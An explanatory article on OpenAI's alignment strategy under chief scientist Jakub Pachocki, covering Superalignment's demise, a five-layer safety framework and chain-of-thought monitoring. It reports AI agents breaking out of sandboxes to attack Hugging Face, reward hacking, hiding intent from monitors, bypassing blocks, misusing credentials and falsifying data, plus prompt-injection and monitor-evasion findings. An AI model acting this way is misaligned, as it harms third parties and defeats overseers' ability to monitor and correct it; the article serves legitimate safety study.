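# Jakub Pachocki on how OpenAI plans to align superhuman AI systems

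## The Superalignment plan and what Pachocki said about its end

Jakub Pachocki has been chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since May 2024, when cofounder Ilya Sutskever left. According to OpenAI (2024), he has led research there since 2017, including the development of the language model GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2.

Since July 2025, Pachocki has explained in an interview, a livestream and an essay how OpenAI plans to align AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI already had a plan for this when he took the post. Sutskever and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, had launched it in July 2023 as Superalignment, but the team behind it lasted less than a year.

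### Basic concepts

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) defines alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems smarter than people on a large number of critical dimensions. Such a system could still be worse than people at some things.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up knowledge and abilities as it does. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before it answers or acts. This writing is called its chain of thought. According to Pachocki, the first results that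 gave OpenAI confidence in scaling up this kind of training came in mid-2023, the same season the company announced Superalignment.

At the time, developers usually aligned chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from several responses to the same request. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

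All of this depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike did not expect that to last. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, he said that GPT-4 was not smart enough to hide malicious code where a reviewer would miss it, but that future models might be. Reviewers would then be unable to tell a system that is really trying to help from one that is only pretending to. Leike also agreed that RLHF might teach a model to avoid the mistakes that people would find, rather than mistakes in general, as its developers want.

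Both plans start from this difficulty. Pachocki describes it as a problem of generalization, meaning how a model's trained behavior carries over to situations unlike its training. Future systems will work where nobody can check them closely, and he wants them to hold human values "regardless of whether they believe they're under human supervision".

### The plan of July 2023

Leike and Sutskever published the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* on July 5, 2023. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of steering or controlling such a system. Their team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that researches how to align AI systems. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use its work to align more capable systems step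 by step.

The first researcher would itself have to be aligned, and most of the plan concerned how to do that.

1. *Training.* The team needed a training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge. One source would be scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Leike gave the example of an assistant that looks for bugs in a large program. Confirming a bug that the assistant has pointed out is much easier than finding every bug unaided, so people can supervise the assistant and then use it to supervise the system that writes the code. The team would also study generalization, to learn how a model extends the supervision it gets on easy tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
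2. *Validation.* The team would automate the search for problematic behavior (robustness) and for problematic structures inside the model (automated interpretability). Leike wanted these checks kept strictly apart from training, because a model trained on its own test can pass without being aligned.
3. *Stress testing.* The team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

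Leike was optimistic because he thought that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, people could check an automated researcher's work even when they could not have produced it themselves. The announcement did not mention reading a model's chain of thought, which later became OpenAI's main bet for checking whether alignment has worked.

The team gave itself four years, which puts the deadline in July 2027. Leike said this was the most ambitious deadline the team thought it could meet, not a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. The announcement also set a demanding standard for success, which included convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved.

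The best-known part of the announcement was OpenAI's pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train and run models. Leike said that the figure covered everything OpenAI could use at that moment plus everything it had ordered. It did not cover later purchases, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would equal 2% of the new total. The pledge was still large by the standards of the field, and Leike called it far more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been spending on alignment.

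He added that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another group good at scaling up methods might use much of it.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's main published experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023. Nobody could yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested an analogy in which a small model supervised a large one. Sutskever and Leike were coauthors, and the paper thanks Pachocki for technical insights.

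The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label fresh examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison they also trained a copy of the strong model on the correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − supervisor's score)

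Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered half of the gap. If it copied all of the supervisor's answers, including the errors, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues ran them on three kinds of task:

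| Task | Result of simple training on weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | About half of the gap typically recovered when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 80%, with an added "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when intermediate models passed the labels up in small steps |
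| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | A further 10 to 20 points, after extra training on the text of the answers |

The confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the strong model for making confident predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. It worked best when the gap between the weak and strong models was large, and it sometimes reduced performance when the gap was small.

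It was encouraging that the students beat their teachers at all. The strong model may already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so that the weak labels only have to bring it out. The third row of the table is more sobering. The method did worst at predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF and was the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. Burns and colleagues concluded that human-level supervision, used naively, would not be enough to align superhuman models. They offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

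They also gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. GPT-4's pretraining text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks at human level. No such text exists for superhuman tasks, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

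### The end of the team

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but Altman returned within days. People familiar with the team told the journalist Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that Sutskever never came back to work and had no part in directing the team after that. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on May 14, 2024, and Leike resigned within hours.

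The two leaders described OpenAI very differently as they left. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed its leadership and Pachocki as his successor (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). In posts quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

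OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company told reporters that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. The company's quarterly budgets gave it a far smaller share, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more capacity between budgets. Five said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or equity, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Their accounts agree with what Leike said under his own name, which makes the shortage itself hard to doubt.

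It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its pledge. One source said the company never told the team how it would count the 20%. It could have meant an equal portion each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the second case, the team could have been short of compute until May 2024 without OpenAI breaking the pledge, since the four years had barely begun. Because the pledge could be read this way, the team had very little to hold the company to.

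OpenAI later restated the pledge in broader terms. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked Altman what the company was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would keep the promise over multiple years. Altman wrote on August 1, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". Leike's interview partly supports this, since he had also said that other teams might use the compute. But the purpose had changed. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and had described the team's work as an addition to its efforts to make current models safe, whereas "safety efforts" can include both.

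More people left that summer. Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) remained by late August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned earlier, said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

### Pachocki and Chen's reply

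In July 2025, MIT Technology Review asked Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, about this. Chen called the departures personal decisions. Both said that alignment was now part of the company's core work and no longer the responsibility of one team. Pachocki added that once-theoretical risks had become practical.

Chen's answer is compatible with Kokotajlo's account, since a personal decision to leave can also be a judgment on the employer. But the answer leaves out the reasons for leaving. Leike said he left over the company's priorities, and Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in its leadership.

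The claim about core work is better supported. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar point in their May 2024 reply to Leike, which called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Pachocki has since given a technical argument for it in his 2026 essay, where he writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with general progress in AI. One of his examples is RLHF, an alignment method that was also key to training the first AI assistants. A team cut off from the main research program might miss advances like this.

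The same example shows that dissolving the team made OpenAI's safety spending harder to check. Outsiders could at least compare a separate team's budget with a public promise, as Kahn did. Once alignment is everyone's work, the company has to decide whether a training run that makes a model both more obedient and more useful counts as safety, and by counting generously it could meet almost any target. In 2026 OpenAI also merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The merger fits what Chen and Pachocki had said a year earlier, and it also places the safety teams under the executive in charge of the research they are supposed to check.

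Events have supported Pachocki's remark about practical risks. In 2023 Leike said his team was working on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". By September 2026 Pachocki could point to a real case, a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to one limit, not manipulating people, but they otherwise went beyond their task and did things that Pachocki thought conflicted with the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere in training.

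## The five layers of safety, from the model's values to its surroundings

In a presentation streamed on October 28, Pachocki said OpenAI divides the problem of safety into five layers, which he ordered from the most internal to the model to the most external (OpenAI, 2025). The table lists the questions he raised about each layer and what would remain uncertain even if that layer worked.

| Layer | Pachocki's questions | What the layer cannot guarantee |
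|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | What does the AI fundamentally care about? Can it keep to high-level principles? What does it do when objectives are unclear or in conflict? Does it love humanity? | Competence: a well-meaning model can still make a harmful mistake |
| Goal alignment | How does the AI interact with people and follow instructions? | That the goal is a good one, or that the instructions cover every case |
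| Reliability | Does the AI know how likely it is to be right? Is it dependable on easy tasks, and does it express uncertainty on hard ones? Can it cope with somewhat unfamiliar environments? | Good aims: a model can dependably do the wrong thing |
| Adversarial robustness | Can the AI withstand targeted attacks from people or other AIs? | Good behavior when nobody is attacking it |
| Systemic safety | How secure is the system? What data can the AI see, and what devices can it use? | Good use of the access that the AI does have |

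Pachocki defined systemic safety as guarantees about the whole system that do not rely on the AI's intelligence or alignment, which makes it different in kind from the other layers.

### An illustration

Suppose a company tells an AI agent on Friday evening to raise another model's score on a mathematics test by Monday. The agent can use part of a data center, and nobody will look at its work over the weekend.

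The agent might find the test's answers and train the model on them. The model's score would rise without the improvement in mathematical ability that the company wanted. This is a failure of goal alignment. An agent that understood the goal perfectly could still fail on values. For example, it might shut down another team's experiment to get more computing power because nobody had told it not to.

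An agent can be unreliable without any bad intent. For example, it might run one experiment, get a lucky result and report it as a real improvement, when it should have repeated the run and said how sure it was. Adversarial robustness fails if the agent downloads a dataset containing a hidden instruction to send the model to an outside address, and follows the instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

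Systemic safety would limit the damage, whatever the agent tries to do. If its account has no permission to stop other teams' experiments and its machines have no internet access, it cannot end the experiment or send the model out over the internet. But these limits would not keep it from training on the test answers, because choosing training data is part of its job.

### Why Pachocki puts values first

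Pachocki called value alignment the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. His argument starts with the tasks future systems will do. In October 2025 he estimated that models could handle tasks that take people about five hours, and he thought it would be reasonable to devote entire data centers to problems such as scientific breakthroughs. He said that tasks become difficult to specify completely as they reach or exceed the limits of human ability. The person giving the instructions may not know which methods exist, let alone which to forbid, so the model has to rely on its own principles where the instructions leave something open.

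OpenAI already has a mild form of this problem with ChatGPT. Its published Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but Pachocki said on the OpenAI livestream that the space of possible situations is "enormous" and that finding the right boundaries becomes "a tough intelligence problem". Reasoning models do better when they think longer about the trade-offs. He added that this is harder to train for than mathematics.

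Better reasoning can help a model work out what a principle requires, but the model also has to act on the answer. Pachocki explains why long tasks need good values, though he does not show that anyone can train a model to have them. His argument is no reason to neglect the outer layers in the meantime.

In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki defined the two innermost layers more fully. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish "the goal set before it", which includes knowing whose instructions take priority and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment is "a more intrinsic property", the ability to hold high-level principles and generalize from them, so that the model acts reasonably even when its objectives conflict or its situation is unfamiliar or adversarial. He writes that an aligned AI should act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity".

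He concedes that the boundary between the two can be blurry, because an AI that truly cares about a goal has to infer the intent and values behind it. In the weekend agent example, the company wants a higher score but also wants its other experiments left alone, so shutting one down is a failure to understand the goal as well as a failure of values. The new definition also overlaps with adversarial robustness, which had its own layer in 2025.

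### Two ways to train for alignment

Pachocki describes two classes of training methods that developers use today and finds a weakness in each.

Developers can reward aligned behavior during reinforcement learning. As the model practices tasks, a grader, usually another AI, adjusts the reward based on how well the model's actions match a written "spec" or "constitution" or a model of people's preferences. Pachocki says this usually works very well and companies rely on it to build AI assistants. But it can be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers and how well the model generalizes to the rest. For example, if the weekend agent's training punished copying test answers but never involved sharing a data center, whether the agent leaves other teams' experiments alone would depend on how it generalizes.

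Developers can also draw on what the model learned in pretraining. They can write training texts that encourage aligned behavior, or focus the model on the "aligned" part of its pretraining data. Pachocki's example is the persona selection model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training selects among them. But good dispositions may not survive further training. If a model whose reasoning is generally aligned gets enough training on very hard objectives, it can learn to adjust that reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal. The weekend agent might conclude that the other team would gladly give up its machines. Pachocki thinks something like this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another developer's model.

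OpenAI works on both. Its improvements to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Combining the methods may help, but harder tasks make both more difficult, because they take models further from the situations that graders have covered and require more of the training that can wear down good dispositions.

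Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that Pachocki blurs the distinction between following rules and having a good character. In his view, OpenAI's Model Spec mainly gives a model rules, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is meant to shape a character that wants to be good and helps to keep itself that way. He thinks only the character approach can work in situations far from those in training, and he disagrees that this approach is especially prone to motivated reasoning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks the distinction matters little for alignment and that the underlying problems are mostly prosaic. The incidents Pachocki cites cannot settle this disagreement, because the models involved differed in much more than this part of their training.

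Mowshowitz also doubts that "love for humanity" is the right target. He considers it a good virtue but a poor description of what people ultimately want from a superintelligence, and he sees no reason to expect it to generalize as they would like. For example, a system that cares about people's welfare might conclude that it should make their decisions for them. Pachocki writes that the field lacks a satisfactory theory of generalization and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

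### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A main motive was to find solutions to the test.

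The agents largely kept to the boundary against social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be social engineering and asked the others to agree or veto the idea. The agent that replied rejected it. Some agents also refused to take part in the break-ins. Pachocki cites the incident as an example of the brittleness he finds in reward-based training, since the agents kept to this boundary but crossed others.

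OpenAI's investigation also found that the agents applied some habits from training too broadly. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI believes that the agents began sending unauthorized messages because they generalized from exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In one exchange, an agent held back because attacking a real company seemed outside its task, but when another agent told it to go ahead, it took this as authorization.

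Systemic safety failed too. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox exposed to them. OpenAI had also left out several protections that its public products have. When it later recreated the conditions, it found that using ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This is not a guarantee in Pachocki's sense, because it depends partly on the model following those instructions.

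OpenAI responded at both ends of the framework. It is building more isolated sandboxes with tighter network controls, and expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. New exercises are meant to teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and stay within their permissions on long tasks. Pachocki warns that agents will be able to get into "any but the most secure infrastructure", which makes the sandbox work urgent.

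### Measured gains in GPT-6 Astra

Pachocki writes that Astra is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. These are its main comparisons:

| Test | What counts as failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI has just blocked the agent's command | Retrying a similar command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
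| The agent meets a warning or an access error at work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking tasks, with an off-limits target planted nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges the agent to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
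| Replay of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra also did better on the middle layers. In one reliability test, the model gets a question that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of its final answers and Astra in 1.6%, according to figures OpenAI added later in September. To test robustness, the security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

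OpenAI built the blocked-command and warning tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. It developed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and says it made no training exercises to match that test, although it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks. OpenAI published other results for Sol on the planted-target test, including 48% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and 59.6% in a later run, but Astra's result was always zero. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks, and that it ran the test with its production safeguards switched off.

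Mowshowitz finds the zeros worrying. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, he argues that Astra probably recognized the planted target as a trap, and that a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it would also score zero. He would have found a drop of 50% to 75% more reassuring. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that OpenAI suppressed particular behaviors without changing the motives behind them. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the gains came from general techniques that were in development long before the incident, and that the planted-target test was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning. He agreed, though, that models' awareness of being tested makes alignment hard to measure.

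The replay of coding tasks is less open to this objection. OpenAI had both models write the next turn in real conversations with its employees, while another AI simulated the responses of their tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out all cases where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Mowshowitz accepts that this looks more like real progress, and Greenblatt guesses that Astra is more aligned than Sol. However, the flags came from a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less about misbehavior than Sol's, so part of the drop could come from weaker detection.

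Some of the remaining flags were for failures much like those in the weekend example. When an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported another large improvement. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

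The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the test most relevant to Pachocki's case for values. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Without a clear rule, Astra's values did not reliably keep it from attacking outside targets.

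Even this result is hard to interpret, because Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute was running further experiments to find out.

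## Reading the model's reasoning to check its values

Astra's chain of thought contained signs that it suspected a test, which its test scores could not have shown. Pachocki hopes to use a model's chain of thought to check whether it has taken on the values that its developers tried to teach it.

### Why checking may matter more than training

In his essay, Pachocki writes that the ability to test alignment techniques is arguably more important than the techniques themselves. His reason is that there is no theory of generalization, so developers cannot predict from a training method how a model will act in a new situation and have to run the model to find out.

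A company with a reliable way to check its model's values can find failures, change the training and hold the model back in the meantime, even if its training method is mediocre. A company with an excellent method but no check would have fewer failures, but it wouldn't know where they are and might learn of one only after giving the model a task that matters.

Checking a model's values also helps developers choose between training methods. Pachocki made this point in a March 2026 interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that researchers need to understand the model before they can evaluate possible remedies for bad generalization. He mentioned changing the pretraining data and using inoculation prompting, an Anthropic technique in which developers tell a model during training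 that a bad behavior is acceptable there, so that it does not learn to behave badly elsewhere.

### How the monitoring works

Chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main bet here, works as follows:

1. Much of a reasoning model's ability on hard tasks comes from its chain of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning scores the result, such as whether a program runs correctly. Nobody scores the writing that led to it.
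3. Training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to good results, but the model gains nothing by making that reasoning look better to a reader. It has no direct incentive to leave out a bad intention.
4. Another AI model reads the text and flags signs of bad intentions or behavior.

The weekend agent described earlier might write in its chain of thought that the test's answers are in a shared folder and that training on them would raise the score. A monitor could flag this before the training run began. If the company couldn't read this reasoning, it might see only a higher score on Monday.

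A model's answers reveal less about its values than its reasoning does, because developers train the answers directly. Pachocki's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains to be polite and nice. It might leave a motive out of its answer because mentioning it would seem unkind or unsafe, or because the model is misaligned and hiding the motive.

Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons why the reasoning tends to be informative. The first, from *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), is that language models have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind them, does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is that models have struggled to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told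 to.

Pachocki compares the method to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Developers do not train activations or an unsupervised chain of thought to look good to an inspector, so both may reveal what the model is really doing. The chain of thought is usually in English, though, and this advantage matters more as models handle more advanced concepts, which are hard to recognize in a long list of numbers.

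He also argued in the interview that oversight would grow as models became more capable. If models improve mainly by reasoning for longer, each gain in ability produces more text for a monitor to read. The argument fails for a model that improves by doing more reasoning without writing it out, because the monitor gets no additional text.

Monitoring also misses bad tendencies that do not depend on written reasoning. For example, a model might flatter users without writing down a plan to do so. Pachocki acknowledges this limit, and in March he said the method was not a complete solution to alignment "by a long shot". On the OpenAI livestream in October 2025, he noted that nobody can prove mathematically that the method will work. He added that keeping training from working against the monitor is "only half the battle", since ideally training would make the model easier to monitor.

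### How the rule shaped OpenAI's products

The mechanism works only if OpenAI keeps the chain of thought out of training. For this reason, the company hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says he did not want to consider releasing the model any other way.

He argues that users would treat visible reasoning as part of the product. They would complain about rude or disturbing passages, and OpenAI would eventually have to train the reasoning to be helpful and harmless, as it trains answers. The model would then learn to write thoughts that people like to read. On the livestream, Pachocki called the alternative "controlled privacy" for the model.

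ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning instead. OpenAI can make the summary presentable without changing how the model thinks. Pachocki called these summaries "a bit of a stopgap" and said the longer-term solution was for the model to talk to the user while it works.

Hiding the text also protects OpenAI's business by making it harder for competitors to train their own models on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Pachocki writes that monitorability was the bigger priority throughout. In the interview he said he had not thought of distillation at first, but that it had since been "a big factor as well". The two accounts are compatible, though outsiders cannot check how much each motive mattered. With the text hidden, they also depend largely on OpenAI to learn what its models' reasoning contains.

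Other developers have endorsed the main idea. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They called reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for AI safety. They also warned that monitoring misses some misbehavior and that the opportunity may be fragile, so developers should consider how their design decisions affect it. Pachocki and Chen co-wrote the paper, as did Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who have both criticized OpenAI.

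### What happens when training penalizes bad thoughts

In research published in March 2025, OpenAI tested lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor spotted bad intentions in its written reasoning. The researchers were studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They used coding tasks, where people cannot realistically catch every hack because a single piece of work may run to more than 10,000 lines.

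An older model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought of a stronger reasoning model, o3-mini. It caught reward hacking far better than a monitor that saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. This suggested that a weaker AI system that people trust could monitor a stronger one.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but after too much of it they kept hacking and learned to leave their intent out of the chain of thought. This made the monitor much less useful. The researchers recommended against strong direct pressure on the reasoning, even if a developer has to accept somewhat worse behavior.

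Google found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's safety work on its latest model, including a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

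| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features associated with reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judged by what the model wrote, this run would have shown a large improvement, although the behavior had become more common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a monitor relying on those mentions would have missed a good part of the hacking but not all of it.

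Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident is evidence from a competitor for Pachocki's rule, and it shows how easily a developer can break the rule without meaning to.

### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

To find out whether monitoring is getting better or worse, developers need to measure monitorability, meaning how far someone can detect a model's misbehavior from its chain of thought and other output. OpenAI introduced a set of tests for this in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025. The accompanying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, lists Pachocki as a coauthor and describes three kinds of test:

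| Test | Set-up | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and compare the model's behavior with and without it | Whether the change influenced the model |
| Process | The model solves a problem that allows only a few approaches | Which approach the model used |
| Outcome-property | The model's finished work may have some property, such as cheating on a test | Whether the work has that property |

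The researchers score the monitor by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = share of positive cases the monitor flags × share of negative cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work. The intervention tests use a more complicated version of this score, because a hint changes the model's behavior only some of the time.

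Guan and colleagues found most models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought generally revealed more, as expected from Pachocki's argument about scaling, and reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time. They also found that a developer can often match a large model's ability by letting a smaller one think for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run this way, so Pachocki's hopes rest partly on developers being willing to pay more for models whose reasoning can be read.

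In April 2026, the same team released most of the test data and the code for calculating the score, so other developers can measure their own models in the same way. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a filtering method that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to random noise.

OpenAI soon had to use the score on its own mistake. In 2026 its staff disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several released models. They found the problem by building a system to detect such errors and scanning past training runs. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts at tasks.

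OpenAI concluded that this probably did little harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning did not measurably change their scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got a similar score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed a draft of the disclosure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, it mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare thoughts. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning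 it without changing anything the monitorability score measures. Redwood estimated that there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something like this.

Even then, Redwood thought, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, but developers would lose evidence about the model's goals. That makes the scenario more serious for Pachocki's plan than for everyday security, because he wants to use the chain of thought to learn what a model values, including values it has not yet acted on.

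According to Redwood, Anthropic had made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning of three of its models to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems. Pachocki does not mention OpenAI's accident in his essay, although he writes that the company has "strived to maintain" the rule.

### From promising to diminishing

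Pachocki was hopeful about monitoring until at least the spring of 2026. On the October 2025 livestream, he described very promising results, including work with outside researchers on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. In March 2026, according to The Transcript Desk, he said keeping training separate from the reasoning gave him "a lot of hope" of understanding how models' motives change as they improve. OpenAI had described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might not last.

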